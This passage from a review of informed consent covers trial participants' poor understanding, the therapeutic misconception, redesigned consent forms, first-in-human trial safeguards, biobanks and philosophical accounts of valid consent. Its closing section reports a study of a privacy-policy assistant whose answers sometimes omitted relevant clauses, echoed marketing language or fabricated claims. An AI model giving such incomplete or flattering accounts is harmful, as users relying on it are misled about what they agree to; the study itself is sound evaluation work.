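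Understanding did not improve in 30 years, although researchers spent much of that time trying to improve it. Tam and colleagues suggest that people may have reached the limit of what they can take in, that trials have become more complicated, or that researchers have not tried hard enough. They note that their data may be too weak to show a modest gain.

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, were stricter about which studies they accepted, leaving out interviews and surveys that asked people only whether they felt informed. They ended up with 14 studies, in which understanding varied widely. In an Argentine study 10% of participants understood randomisation, while 96% did in one group in an American HIV vaccine study. In a malaria vaccine study in Mali, 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural ones.

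Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of participants understood placebos, randomisation and risks, but in several of the studies they reviewed, at least half understood randomisation. The review does support their worry that patients overrate what they know, so many will mistakenly say yes when a doctor asks whether they understand. In the Argentine study, 51.4% of participants rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% showed a high level when researchers tested them.

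A newer analysis has problems of its own, so it does not settle which rates are closer to the truth. *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) pooled 117 studies with 22,118 participants. It estimates that 39.4% understood randomisation, 4.8% understood placebos and 97.5% understood confidentiality. Tam and colleagues' earlier estimate for confidentiality was 66.2%. The confidence interval for placebos is 4.4% to 5.2%. It is hard to see how studies that disagree this widely could yield such a precise average, so the 4.8% should not replace Tam and colleagues' 53.3% for placebos.

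Better tests of understanding would help more than further pooling of study results. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials*, reviewed 148 studies and found only three questionnaires or similar tools with strong evidence that they measure understanding reliably, and the most widely used questionnaire was not among them.

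Researchers know less about what patients understand in ordinary treatment. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska think patients outside trials probably understand less, because researchers explain more carefully than busy doctors do. That is plausible, but *Struggling with extensive informed consent procedures for cancer trials* (2022) found little difference on one basic point. At a German cancer centre, 20% of trial patients and 20% of patients receiving routine care could not name their cancer correctly.

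Millum and Bromwich (2021) argue in *Informed Consent* that some people who misunderstood this much still gave valid consent, though this is disputed.

### The therapeutic misconception

People in clinical trials often assume that the researchers will choose the treatment that is best for them, as their own doctor would. In 1982 the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named this mistake the therapeutic misconception, after interviewing psychiatric patients who had joined studies.

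*Therapeutic Misconception*, a Psychiatric News report on Appelbaum's 2021 lecture, summarises a 1987 paper in which he and his colleagues studied 88 participants. Of these, 60% did not know that chance decided who got which treatment, and 44% did not realise they might get a placebo. Half believed the researchers would adjust their dose to their needs, and 40% expected their needs to decide which treatment group they joined.

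One of Appelbaum's interviews shows that someone can understand a trial's design and still not believe that chance will decide her own treatment. A 25-year-old graduate had joined a comparison of two drugs and a placebo for borderline personality disorder. She described the three groups without prompting, said that assignment was random and knew that neither she nor the doctors would know who got what. When the interviewer asked how her own medicine would be chosen, she said she had no idea and added, "I hope it isn't by chance." She correctly defined "random" as a lottery, but after thinking aloud about whether her study worked that way, she concluded that it did not.

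She would have done well on a questionnaire about randomisation, but she did not apply what she knew to herself. People can likewise know that companies sell data and still be astonished when a company sells theirs.

Some researchers replied that such confusion was to be expected of psychiatric patients. But *Assessment of Therapeutic Misconception in Older Schizophrenia Patients With a Brief Instrument* reports that when Charles Lidz, one of Appelbaum's co-authors, and others interviewed 225 people in 44 mostly non-psychiatric studies, 31% misunderstood how far the researchers would tailor treatment to them. In 2012 Appelbaum's team tested a ten-item scale on people in trials at four American medical centres, and about half showed some form of the misconception.

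How common the therapeutic misconception is depends on how it is defined. Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*, complained that researchers had not agreed on a definition after 25 years. One item on the 2012 scale, which Psychiatric News reproduces, is the claim that benefiting participants is a researcher's main job. Someone who agrees with it may be wrong about how trials work, or may just think that researchers ought to put patients first. More people showed the misconception on questions about benefit (35%) than on questions about individual treatment (24.5%), which have clearer factual answers.

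Other participants know that they are in an experiment but misjudge the odds. *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* (2023) describes how Sam Horng and Christine Grady distinguished the therapeutic misconception from "therapeutic misestimation", which means greatly overestimating the chance of benefit or underestimating the risk. Horng and Grady think that the misconception always matters ethically, while the importance of a misestimation depends on its size and on the person. For example, underestimating the risk of nerve damage in the fingertips is a more serious mistake for a violinist than for someone who types with two fingers.

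Appelbaum does not blame deliberate deception. Researchers avoid the word "experiment" and give trials names such as BEST, MAGIC and MIRACL. Many participants also have no practical reason to separate the roles of doctor and researcher, because the person who recruits them may be the doctor who has treated them for years. *Patients' knowledge about their involvement in clinical trials* (2022) reports that between 5% and 10% of participants in a multicentre survey did not know they were in a study, and that about 24% had simply trusted the doctor's decision to enrol them.

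### What helps people understand

Researchers have tried to improve understanding with shorter forms, plainer forms, videos, quizzes and longer conversations. Tam and colleagues cite an analysis of such experiments, which found that better-designed consent forms and longer discussions improved understanding significantly, while multimedia did not.

The clearest recent test of forms is by Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*. They began with the 21-page form that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb had used in a real stroke-prevention trial. They cut its 7,080 words to 3,941, lowered its reading level from eleventh to sixth grade, put the risks in tables and added timelines of clinic visits. They also wrote a three-page version. Then they randomly assigned 334 American adults to read one of the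 three forms, imagine joining the trial and answer 14 questions from memory:

| | 21 pages | 14 pages | 3 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

The plainer 14-page form more than doubled the share of readers who could name the main risk. Nearly everyone felt well informed whichever form they read. Readers of the three-page form scored no better overall than readers of the original, perhaps because it left out details that the quiz covered. Of those who read the three-page form, 14.5% wanted to know more about the study's procedures.

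The test conditions were more favorable than those in a real clinic, since participants were not ill, knew they would face questions, and could not rush through the website because every page had a timer. Emanuel and colleagues also report that the better form did not raise scores among less educated and minority participants, who needed help most. Still, rewriting the document raised scores by 14 points, a large gain for a change that costs almost nothing to repeat. Bristol Myers Squibb and Johnson & Johnson have already adopted parts of the approach in their standard forms.

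The result also bears on the "key information" rule, which since 2019 has required most consent forms for US federally funded research to begin with a short, focused summary of the facts most likely to help a person decide whether to take part. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drug trials, published draft guidance with a sample summary. Emanuel and colleagues based their three-page form on that sample, and they warn that participants routinely ignore the full-length form when researchers attach a summary to it. The rule may well help people who would otherwise read nothing, but it doesn't make the other 20 pages any easier to understand. A plain 14-page form would help people who do read the full form.

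Videos and electronic forms have a mixed record of improving understanding. Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing therapeutic misconception*, asked 154 patients with conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and depression to consider a hypothetical trial. About half first watched a video explaining placebos, random assignment and why doctors do not know who gets which treatment. On a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception, those who saw the video averaged 26.4 and the others 30.9. The video did not make people significantly less willing to join, though researchers usually object that such blunt explanations will put people off. *Comparative Effectiveness of eConsent* (2023) reviewed 20 studies comparing electronic consent with paper forms. Participants using the electronic version understood as much or more, but many of the differences were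 not statistically significant.

Doctors can also ask patients to repeat the information in their own words, then correct any mistakes. This should work better than asking patients whether they understand, since people are bad at judging that. Koch recommends it, but the gain can be small. In a randomised trial of surgical patients in US veterans' hospitals, which Aaron Fink and colleagues published in 2010, repeating back raised the average comprehension score by only about three percentage points.

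None of these methods brought everyone to full understanding. Even with the best form in Emanuel and colleagues' study, about a third of readers could not name the drug's most common risk minutes after reading about it.

### Deciding what to offer before asking

Doctors can only tell patients what somebody knows, whether on a form or in conversation, and they often do not know what will happen. Medicine deals with this partly by first deciding what doctors may offer patients, and only then asking patients for consent.

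Spector-Bagdady and London defend this order in their discussion of AI tools in hospitals. A patient can choose whether to describe her symptoms to a mental health chatbot before an appointment, so her consent serves a purpose. But she usually cannot opt out of software that checks every patient's record for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. In both cases, they argue, the hospital must first have good evidence that the tool works. A doctor who has reason to think a tool is faulty cannot solve that problem by getting the patient's consent.

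The same order applies in research, where the evidence does not yet exist. Even after an ethics committee has accepted the risks, researchers must limit them in ways that do not depend on the participant.

### The first people to take a new drug

People in a first-in-human trial can know very little about what the drug will do to them, and some may be healthy volunteers who joined for the payment.

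Long before anyone speaks to her, researchers test the drug on cells and animals and calculate a starting dose. Under a method in the FDA's 2005 guidance, they take the highest dose that did no significant harm to animals, convert it to a human equivalent and divide by a safety factor, normally at least ten:

starting dose = (harmless animal dose ÷ conversion factor) ÷ safety factor

For rats, the conversion factor is about 6.2. If 50 milligrams per kilogram did not harm the rats, the starting dose is (50 ÷ 6.2) ÷ 10, or about 0.8 milligrams per kilogram. The volunteer would receive about 48 milligrams.

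A regulator and an ethics committee review these data and the trial plan. The committee also reads the consent form and checks that the payment is not large enough to tempt people to ignore the risks. A doctor asks her to take part only after these reviews. The doctor can tell her what happened to the animals, what the team will watch for and that nobody knows how people will react, all of which she can understand.

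On the day of dosing, the team usually gives one volunteer the drug and another a placebo, then waits before treating the rest of a small group. Researchers review everyone's results before raising the dose. The plan sets stopping rules in advance, such as halting the trial if one volunteer has a serious reaction that the drug probably caused. Volunteers can leave at any time. If the drug injures a volunteer in the European Union, the sponsor's insurance should pay, because the law requires countries to have compensation systems. American rules mostly require only that researchers tell volunteers whether any compensation is available.

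In London in March 2006, doctors gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, minutes apart, at a dose 500 times smaller than monkeys had tolerated. Within hours all six were critically ill, though all survived. Understanding the consent form would not have made any of them less ill. If the doctors had waited a few hours after the first injection, they would probably have harmed only one man. Under European guidelines, researchers should now leave time between dosing the first participants.

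Ten years later, information would have mattered in a drug trial in the French city of Rennes. A volunteer who had taken the experimental drug for several days went to hospital on a Sunday evening. The next morning, staff gave the others in his group another dose without telling them how ill he was. He died, and four of the others developed neurological symptoms. French inspectors criticised the company running the trial for continuing and for not giving the others the new facts so they could reconsider taking part. People still need information when medical rules of this kind exist, because a volunteer who hears bad news during a trial can protect herself when the staff fail to.

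Patients with advanced cancer often join early trials too, and they have more reason than healthy volunteers to hope for a cure. Phase I trials, the earliest stage, mainly test safety and dosage. Tam and colleagues found that participants in these trials were more likely than others to know the risks and their freedom to withdraw, but less likely to understand the study's purpose and more likely to have the therapeutic misconception.

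### Samples for studies that nobody has planned

A biobank stores blood, tissue and health records for future research. Nobody has thought of most of that research yet, so the biobank cannot describe it to donors. Instead, it asks for broad consent, which is agreement to a general kind of use under stated rules.

UK Biobank recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010. It asked them for blood, measurements and access to their medical records, and told them it would use these for many kinds of health research. It replaced their names with codes. Scientists who want the data have to apply, explain their project and accept conditions, which include not trying to identify anyone. Volunteers do not approve each study, but an outside ethics body has advised on how the organisation runs. Volunteers can stop further contact, stop the biobank from collecting more from their records, or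 stop all further use of their data and samples, but UK Biobank cannot remove their data from research already done.

The American rules for broad consent require researchers to describe the types of research they may do, and to warn people that they may not hear about particular studies, including some they would have refused. But researchers often need no consent to use samples from which identifying information has been removed, so the choice covers less research than it seems to.

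Broad wording without such arrangements can lead to research that participants object to. In the early 1990s researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe, who live by the Grand Canyon and had a high rate of diabetes. The consent form mentioned medical and behavioural disorders in general, but the members believed they were helping with diabetes research. Researchers later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migration, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples. A longer form might have helped a little, but a committee that included Havasupai members and could refuse studies would have helped much more, because those members would have known which projects would offend the tribe.

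The protections in these two settings depend to different degrees on what the participant understands:

| Protection | First-in-human trial | Biobank | Does it work if she has misunderstood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review | Regulator and ethics committee approve the plan | Ethics review, and a check on each application | Yes |
| Limits on exposure | Low dose, small groups, pauses | Coded data, conditions on scientists | Yes |
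| Power to stop | Stopping rules | Biobank can refuse or end access | Yes |
| Compensation | Insurance or medical care, depending on the country | Seldom available | Partly, since she may have to claim it |
| Withdrawal | At any time, but the drug stays in her body | Stops future use only | No |

Participants can use the right to withdraw only if they know they have it, remember it and feel free to use it. In Tam and colleagues' analysis, about a quarter of participants did not understand that they could withdraw, and the share was higher in low-income countries.

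## Whether consent can be valid without understanding

If consent were valid only when the person understood everything she ought to have been told, hardly any click on "I agree" would permit anything, because hardly anyone reads the terms. Many consents to medical research would also be void, since about half of trial participants do not understand randomisation. Most people regard experimenting on competent adults without their valid consent as a grave wrong, yet researchers did not stop their trials in response to the evidence of poor understanding.

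Millum and Bromwich discuss a 2019 study by Laura Beskow and Kevin Weinfurt in which a panel of experts agreed on a list of facts that biobank donors must understand to give valid consent. The experts then learned that a third of potential donors still did not understand everything on the list after reviewing it and retaking a test. On several items, more than 30% of the panel were unwilling to turn away a donor who had got the item wrong. Some panelists wondered whether researchers must tell people more than people must understand to give valid consent. Several philosophers think so, though they disagree about how much understanding is necessary.

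Two cases make their positions easier to compare. Chomanski and Lauwaert (2023), in *Online consent*, use a cookie banner from the European Parliament's website. The banner asks visitors to accept or refuse analytics cookies and provides links to the policies about them. A visitor clicks "accept" without opening the links. The second case, from *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, is about Miguel, who has advanced lung cancer and has nearly run out of treatments. His doctor talks him through a vaccine trial, including the risks, and gives him time to ask questions, and he happily agrees. A week later, after the first injection, she asks whether the risks worry him. The question surprises him because he is sure that a doctor would only give him something safe.

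### The standard view

According to what Millum and Bromwich call the standard view, doctors must disclose certain facts because patients must understand them to consent. The main codes of research ethics adopt this view. One set of international guidelines lists 26 items that researchers must always cover, and requires them to make sure participants have "adequately understood" the information. Adequate understanding need not be complete. For risks, it might mean knowing roughly how likely and how bad the most common and most serious harms are.

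The argument for requiring understanding is that people need information to make a decision, and information they do not understand cannot help them. The legal scholar Alexander Capron writes that disclosure "would otherwise be pointless". Defenders of the requirement disagree about which facts a person must understand. David Wendler and Christine Grady say she must understand those that affect her interests, while Faden and Beauchamp say those that would influence her decision. Faden and Beauchamp also allow that she may have learned the facts somewhere else, so a surgeon who needs an operation may not need anyone to explain it.

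Millum and Bromwich object with two imaginary trials of a drug that can cause headaches, nausea and liver damage. In the first trial, the researcher knows only about the headaches and nausea. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks. In the second, the researcher also knows about the liver damage but doesn't disclose it. Participants in the two trials understand the same things, yet the consent seems valid in the first trial and invalid in the second. The researcher's silence must therefore be what makes the consent invalid.

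A defender could reply that participants need to understand only what the researcher knows. But if understanding is meant to protect their interests, it is hard to see why the facts that one researcher happens to know should be exactly enough. The defender could instead say that participants must understand whatever they could have found out. Then a participant's consent would be void if a friend had read an unpublished study about liver damage, even though the researcher had no way of knowing about the study.

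This is a good argument that the duty to disclose does not come from a need to understand. It gives weaker support to the claim that people can consent without understanding any of the risks, because participants in both trials know about the headaches, the nausea and the possibility of something worse, while Miguel doesn't know there is any risk.

### Three things to understand

Millum and Bromwich think that a person must understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is consenting to. Without this understanding, his act would not be consent. If a patient mishears a request to draw his blood as a question about traffic and says yes, he hasn't consented to the blood draw. He can consent to an injection without knowing its risks, but he must know that it is an injection.

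It is less clear how precisely a person must know what he is agreeing to. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a patient, Vincent, lets his doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He imagines an ordinary syringe, but she uses a much larger gun needle, which the consent form described and which she had offered to show him. He would have refused if he had seen it. Whether he consented depends on what they communicated. If he took "needle" to mean any medical needle, he consented to this one. But if he took it to mean an ordinary syringe while she meant the gun needle, they failed to communicate, and he has not consented to any needle.

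Disclosure has a different purpose, which is to stop the person asking for consent from controlling the decision by controlling the information. She must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it relevant to the decision, and judges that the other person would reasonably expect to hear it. A kind motive for withholding it does not excuse her. *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation* (Bromwich and Millum 2013) discusses three researchers who injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients at a Brooklyn hospital in 1963. The researchers told the patients only that it was a skin test of their immunity, because they thought the word "cancer" would frighten them. Bromwich and Millum call this a form of fraud that invalidated the patients' consent.

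They contrast these patients with Dawn, an imaginary volunteer for a low-risk asthma study. She gives up on a short, readable consent form after two minutes and later tells the researcher that it all seems straightforward. Her consent may still be valid, because she had a fair chance to learn what the study involved.

Even when consent is valid, it may be wrong to go ahead. Millum and Bromwich imagine Billy, who stares out of the window while a doctor explains a trial that involves implanting a device in his brain. They think it would be wrong to enrol him, because researchers also have a duty to help people make good decisions. On their account, greater risk makes this duty more demanding but doesn't change what Billy must understand to consent.

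Their account is less generous to companies with unread terms than it sounds. They compare explaining a study in jargon to explaining it in English to someone who speaks only Spanish. They also say that researchers who keep explaining studies in ways they know people cannot follow risk invalidating the consent. The same objection applies to a company that writes its privacy policy at college level, knowing that most of its customers read at a lower level.

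### Disclosure and understanding as separate conditions

In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020), Tom Dougherty agrees with Millum and Bromwich that disclosure and understanding have separate justifications, but he thinks valid consent requires more understanding than they allow. He keeps a disclosure condition and also requires people to understand the main risks and benefits of what they agree to, and the alternatives to it.

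He bases the disclosure condition on a duty to put people in a good enough position to choose. In an example he takes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, officials dig up hazardous waste, and a pedestrian who takes a shortcut across the site is injured. The officials can say that it was his own choice only if they took reasonable steps to warn him. Likewise, a doctor who fails to tell a man that removing his prostate will make him sterile cannot rely on the man's signature if he would otherwise have refused. The duty extends only to what the doctor could reasonably know. A researcher who gave a patient a radium enema in 1900 had no duty to disclose dangers that nobody had yet discovered, but a researcher who did so in 2000 would have had a duty to disclose them.

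Dougherty thinks this explains more than Millum and Bromwich's idea of illegitimate control. Suppose a researcher does not bother to hand out information sheets because she believes nobody reads them. She has failed the participants, even though she is not deceiving or controlling anyone.

To show that disclosure isn't enough, Dougherty imagines a medic and a trapped refugee who share no language. The medic can pull the refugee from the rubble now, with a 50% risk of paralysing him. Or he can wait for engineers to do it safely, with a 10% chance that the shelter will collapse first and kill the refugee. He could also prop up the roof with a beam, but that would crush the refugee's foot. The medic conveys through gestures only that he could move the refugee, and the refugee gives a thumbs-up.

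The medic has hidden nothing and explained as much as he can. Dougherty still thinks that the thumbs-up does not permit the medic to move the refugee, who knows nothing about the risk of paralysis or the other options. The medic must do what is best for the refugee, as he would if the refugee were unconscious. Dougherty's reason is that people need protection from others, but also need to be able to lift it to have valuable dealings with them. Making consent too easy to give weakens the protection, while making it too hard prevents those dealings. He also suggests that refusing takes less understanding than agreeing, so a thumbs-down might have counted as a valid refusal.

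Millum and Bromwich could answer that the refugee's consent is valid but the medic's duty of care forbids him to act on it. The medic would then do the same thing on either account. But Dougherty's explanation seems more natural, because it is odd to say a man has permitted a 50% risk of paralysis he has never heard of.

Dougherty does not require people to understand everything they consent to. He holds people responsible for their own ignorance if they choose not to learn from a proper disclosure, including those who tick a box without reading terms "of reasonable length". People who try to understand and fail can also accept the risk, as long as they know roughly how likely and how bad the outcomes are, but they cannot take responsibility for ignorance of the major risks and alternatives. Some duties to disclose, such as naming a study's funders, may exist mainly to keep researchers accountable,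 and breaching such a duty does not invalidate consent.

Dougherty is least sure of the condition that everyone else accepts, which is that a person must have a rough idea of what she is agreeing to. Suppose Taylor asks to surprise Cameron, who says yes. Taylor strokes a tendon in Cameron's forearm so that the fingers curl up, which Cameron never knew was possible. Cameron seems to have consented without any description of the act. A defender of the condition could say that Cameron only wanted a new experience, and that this was enough to make the act permissible without consent to it. Dougherty leans towards that answer but finds the debate evenly balanced. Cameron's agreement still has limits, because if the surprise had been a punch, Cameron could fairly complain that the agreement did not cover it.

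### Fair transactions

In a 2011 article, summarised in a blog post by the American research ethics organisation PRIM&R, Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer point out that many people who say consent requires substantial understanding do not conclude that trials with many confused participants are unethical. They propose judging whether the whole transaction treats both sides fairly. Under this approach, the understanding required rises with the risk.

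Miller and Wertheimer compare two trials of treatments for depression. The first tests two standard treatments with similar risks and benefits. The researchers explain the trial clearly, but some participants still believe that the doctor will choose the better treatment for them. Miller and Wertheimer argue that excluding these people would be disrespectful, since they freely chose to join a trial that is a reasonable option for them. The second trial tests an experimental drug against a placebo. A participant with the same mistaken belief does not realise that he might get no active treatment, and Miller and Wertheimer think this mistake invalidates his consent.

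They also consider fairness to researchers. Rigorous tests of understanding take time and money, and it would be unreasonable to demand them for a study that poses little risk to participants. Researchers must still make an honest effort to explain the study, and an ethics committee must still review it.

The blogger doubts that risk should decide the matter, because people ought to know that they are taking part in research, which aims at general knowledge rather than their own good. The Havasupai case supports this objection, because the tribe's complaint was not about physical risk. Miller and Wertheimer could accept the objection, since they say that participation must fit people's preferences and values, but researchers would then need to find out what those values are.

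Miller and Wertheimer care less than the others about whether the consent was valid. In one of their examples, a man asks to borrow a lawn blower, and the owner hears "lawn mower" and says yes. They think the important question is whether the man may take the blower, and that he may. Millum and Bromwich agree that he does nothing wrong, but point out that if he had asked to keep the blower, the owner would have reason to ask for it back. By the same reasoning, a company might be blameless for relying on a customer's mistaken click and still have to delete her data once it learned of the mistake.

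### The right not to know

Chomanski and Lauwaert argue that uninformed consent online, such as agreeing to terms without reading them, can be valid, autonomous and reasonable. They respond only to the objection that users know too little, and leave aside whether users are free or competent. They do not approve of companies writing long, obscure policies.

One argument starts from the right not to know, which bioethicists developed for patients who do not want medical information. A person with this right has no duty to learn the information, and others may not force it on her.

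Chomanski and Lauwaert give several reasons for recognising the right. If a patient may refuse an operation that would help him, he should also be able to refuse information, which is usually less important. Ignorance can also protect people from distress. They borrow the example of Dr Fearful, a cheerful philosopher who asks his doctor not to tell him whether blood tests show a predisposition to dementia, because he would sink into gloom and other people would treat him differently. Sophie, their online counterpart, does not want to see everything Google has collected about her, because it would make her extremely anxious. Few users are like Sophie, but everyone has an interest in not spending hundreds of hours on privacy policies. Finally, deciding what to know is part of running one's own life.

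One might object that a website would then violate a customer's right by showing her a short summary after she clicked. Chomanski and Lauwaert reply that a small box she can ignore does not interfere with her much. They suggest that a company might violate the right by requiring her to pass a comprehension test before agreeing. The quiz that Ma and colleagues gave parents comes close to such a test, though some of those parents could fail it and still consent.

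Chomanski and Lauwaert use an example from Beauchamp and James Childress to get from this right to valid consent. A Jehovah's Witness asks his doctor to do everything possible for him, but does not want to know whether that will include a blood transfusion, which his religion forbids. If the doctor gives him one, he cannot complain of assault. Another Witness, who had no idea that a transfusion was likely and had not asked to remain uninformed, could complain. Both patients are equally ignorant, but the first chose to be. Chomanski and Lauwaert think that a patient who left a sealed envelope of details unopened would also be choosing ignorance, as would the visitor who does not open the Parliament's cookie policy.

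They defend the reasonableness of such choices with a model from economics in which a person decides in two stages. She first chooses how much to find out, then acts on what she has learned. She tries to maximise

expected value of the action − cost of the information

A user who agrees to online terms may have been right to stop looking for more information about them, just as people sensibly join a rugby team without studying injury statistics. Critics of online consent overlook this because they consider only how little she knows when she clicks.

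Andreotta and colleagues object that users cannot weigh the risks because nobody can say how likely they are. Chomanski and Lauwaert answer that there are respectable rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is least bad. People also marry and have children without knowing the odds. This is a fair point, but a cautious person who followed that rule would often decide not to upload her photographs.

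They also argue that giving up control of one's data does not make a choice less autonomous, since employees give up control of their time and landlords give up control of their property. The comparison is imperfect, because an employee normally knows which hours she has sold.

Chomanski and Lauwaert concede that the right not to know can give way when there are excellent reasons, such as preventing serious harm to others. They claim only a presumption that an uninformed click is valid consent, and they accept that a severe enough loss of autonomy could defeat it. In their view, critics would have to show that ordinary online consent involves such a loss.

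The strongest objection comes from John Harris and Kirsty Keywood, who argued in 2001 that a person without crucial information about her life choices "is not in a position to be self-governing". She may have good reasons for not wanting to know when she will probably die, but she cannot defend that wish by appealing to autonomy, just as she could not defend selling herself into slavery that way. This objection undermines only the argument from autonomy, not the arguments from distress and wasted time.

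Chomanski and Lauwaert do not dispute the principle, but they reply that users already have the crucial information. In a 2019 Pew survey, 91% of Americans thought companies tracked at least some of what they did online or on their phones. Caleb Fuller found the same year that 89% of his respondents knew Google collects personal data and 87% knew it records searches. Users can also see that other people have rarely been seriously harmed, and they may know that regulators forbid the worst abuses.

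Users who know that companies track them may still not know what those companies can do with the data. Fuller's respondents knew much less about this than about being tracked, though they tended to overestimate how many uses Google made of their data. Turow and colleagues' survey found similar gaps. Chomanski and Lauwaert admit that people can disagree about which facts are crucial. They also assume that privacy decisions rarely harm others much, which is hard to reconcile with Target's use of some customers' data to identify pregnancies in others.

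Not reading terms may also differ from choosing not to know them. The Jehovah's Witness knew what he was refusing to hear and told his doctor so, but some of the NameDrop students skipped the terms without realising it. Those terms required them to give up their first-born children, and a right not to know could not oblige them to do that. The presumption therefore needs a limit on what the unread terms may contain, much like the one in Llewellyn's blanket assent.

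### What laypeople count as consent

All these philosophers think a serious enough deception invalidates consent, but many other people disagree. In *Commonsense Consent*, Sommers (2020) gave people over two dozen scenarios, such as a man having sex with someone who falsely claimed not to have HIV, or a customer signing a contract after the seller lied about the product. Most laypeople thought the deceived person had consented. This matches what Sommers and Furth-Matzkin found about fine print.

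Sommers proposes that laypeople treat lies differently because they think a lie defeats consent only if it concerns the essence of the act, and not merely something that would have changed the person's mind. This explanation would be circular if the only way to identify the essence were to ask people what defeats consent. Sommers (2023), in *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, therefore tried two tests of how people describe actions. The "by" test predicted their judgments about consent, but asking what someone was "basically doing" did not. If Sommers is right, ordinary people, like Millum and Bromwich, require the person consenting to understand only what the act is, but unlike them do not also require the asker to be honest about its risks.

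Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that laypeople's judgments of whether consent is valid depend on whether the person could decide autonomously, not on whether she did. How she decided seemed to affect how wrong they thought the other party's act was. Most laypeople would therefore probably consider an uninformed but competent adult's click to be valid consent.

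These opinions about invented cases do not show that a deceived patient has no complaint. Laypeople may use "consent" to mean only that someone said yes. Their opinions still have practical effects because laypeople sit on juries.

### The cookie banner and the drug trial

Chomanski and Lauwaert discuss only the banner, and Millum and Bromwich only Miguel, so most of the verdicts below are inferences from the positions:

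| Position | The visitor's click | Miguel's agreement | What an uninformed agreement needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard view | Invalid, unless she already knew the relevant facts | Invalid | Nothing is enough until the person understands |
| Three things to understand | Valid | Valid, though he needs more help | A correct rough description and an honest asker |
| Separate conditions | Probably valid | Probably invalid | Reasonable disclosure and a grasp of the major risks and alternatives |
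| Fair transaction | Valid | Doubtful | Low stakes and an honest effort to explain |
| Right not to know | Presumed valid | Not covered | A choice not to know, by someone who has the crucial facts |

Miguel's case is harder. The right not to know does not help him, because he listened to the explanation and misunderstood it. Miller and Wertheimer would worry about an experimental vaccine with uncertain risks, but he has few other treatments to give up. On Dougherty's account, Miguel cannot waive the need to understand that there are serious risks, and he does not understand this. His doctor may have done nothing wrong the first time, since she did not know he had misunderstood. Once he tells her that he is sure the vaccine is safe, she should explain the risks again before the second injection. Millum and Bromwich would probably agree, because her duty to help him decide well is strong when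 so much is at stake.

The visitor's click passes easily because the banner has a single purpose and two clear buttons, and little is at stake. Many consent requests are worse. If a site treats closing its banner as acceptance, many visitors will wrongly think that closing it refuses cookies. They don't know that they are consenting, so their consent fails even Millum and Bromwich's test.

The photo account also looks worse than the banner. The woman knows that the company will store her pictures, but not that it may scan them for faces. For Millum and Bromwich, permission to store the pictures would not cover scanning them. Even if she agreed to whatever the terms contain, that would not cover scanning, just as agreeing to a surprise does not cover a punch. Dougherty excuses people only for ignoring terms of reasonable length, and Miller and Wertheimer could not assume that the stakes are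 low when nobody knows how the company will use the pictures. Chomanski and Lauwaert would still presume that her click gave valid consent.

Outside protection could make up for some of what she doesn't know. The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan argued in 2003 that if reliable independent reviewers judge a trial to be a good bet for participants, an ignorant decision to join deserves the same treatment as an ignorant decision to refuse. Miguel's trial would probably not qualify, since his chance of benefit is very low. Steinberg also relies on institutions to make up for ignorance, and Miller and Wertheimer require ethics review even for low-risk studies. Chomanski and Lauwaert count on regulators to prevent the worst abuses. But no independent reviewer has judged the photo company's terms reasonable to offer her.

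## Software that explains or accepts terms for people

The woman who skipped the photo company's terms could paste them into a chatbot and ask what she would be agreeing to. It would read them in seconds and could explain them in words she knows. How much this helps depends on whether she asks it only to summarise the terms or also to advise her whether to accept. She can also hand the whole task to an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on websites by itself, and then she may never see the terms.

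### Having a machine read the terms

In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* (2022), published before ChatGPT's release, the legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and Shmuel Becher argued for "smart readers", language models that read contracts and privacy policies for consumers. These models could simplify the wording, fit the explanation to the person, interpret clauses and rank competing contracts by quality. Arbel and Becher also warned that models make mistakes and that companies might write terms to fool them.

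The economic case is strong. If one policy in 1,000 would make a customer walk away, McDonald and Cranor's figures imply that reading pays only if walking away saves her about $750. Asking a chatbot might take half a minute, which at their $4.48 an hour of leisure costs

$4.48 × 30 / 3,600 ≈ $0.037

Now she needs to save only about $37. If the chatbot misses half the clauses that matter, she needs to save about $75, which is still far better than reading the policy herself.

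Smart readers could also make the informed minority large enough to influence terms. Hardly any customers read terms, but the 91 in 1,000 needed to deter a one-dollar clause might well use software that reads them. They would still have to act on what it found, and most of the parents in Ma and colleagues' experiment consented even after seeing which facts they had got wrong. A ranking might do more than a summary, because customers could use it before choosing a company.

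*You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way* (2025) reports on an assistant that answered people's questions about privacy policies. The researchers found problems in 60 of its 368 answers (16.3%). In 13 cases the assistant had loaded only part of the policy. Twelve answers left out relevant information unless the user explicitly asked for it, and 12 repeated the policy's reassuring marketing language. Only five contained fabrications, but one of those recommended a service that complied less well with privacy rules.

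*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025), which analyses the same answers, reports that the researchers did not count an answer as a fabrication when the model filled a gap in the policy from general knowledge, as long as the answer was correct and the policy did not contradict it. A user could easily mistake such an answer for one of the company's promises.

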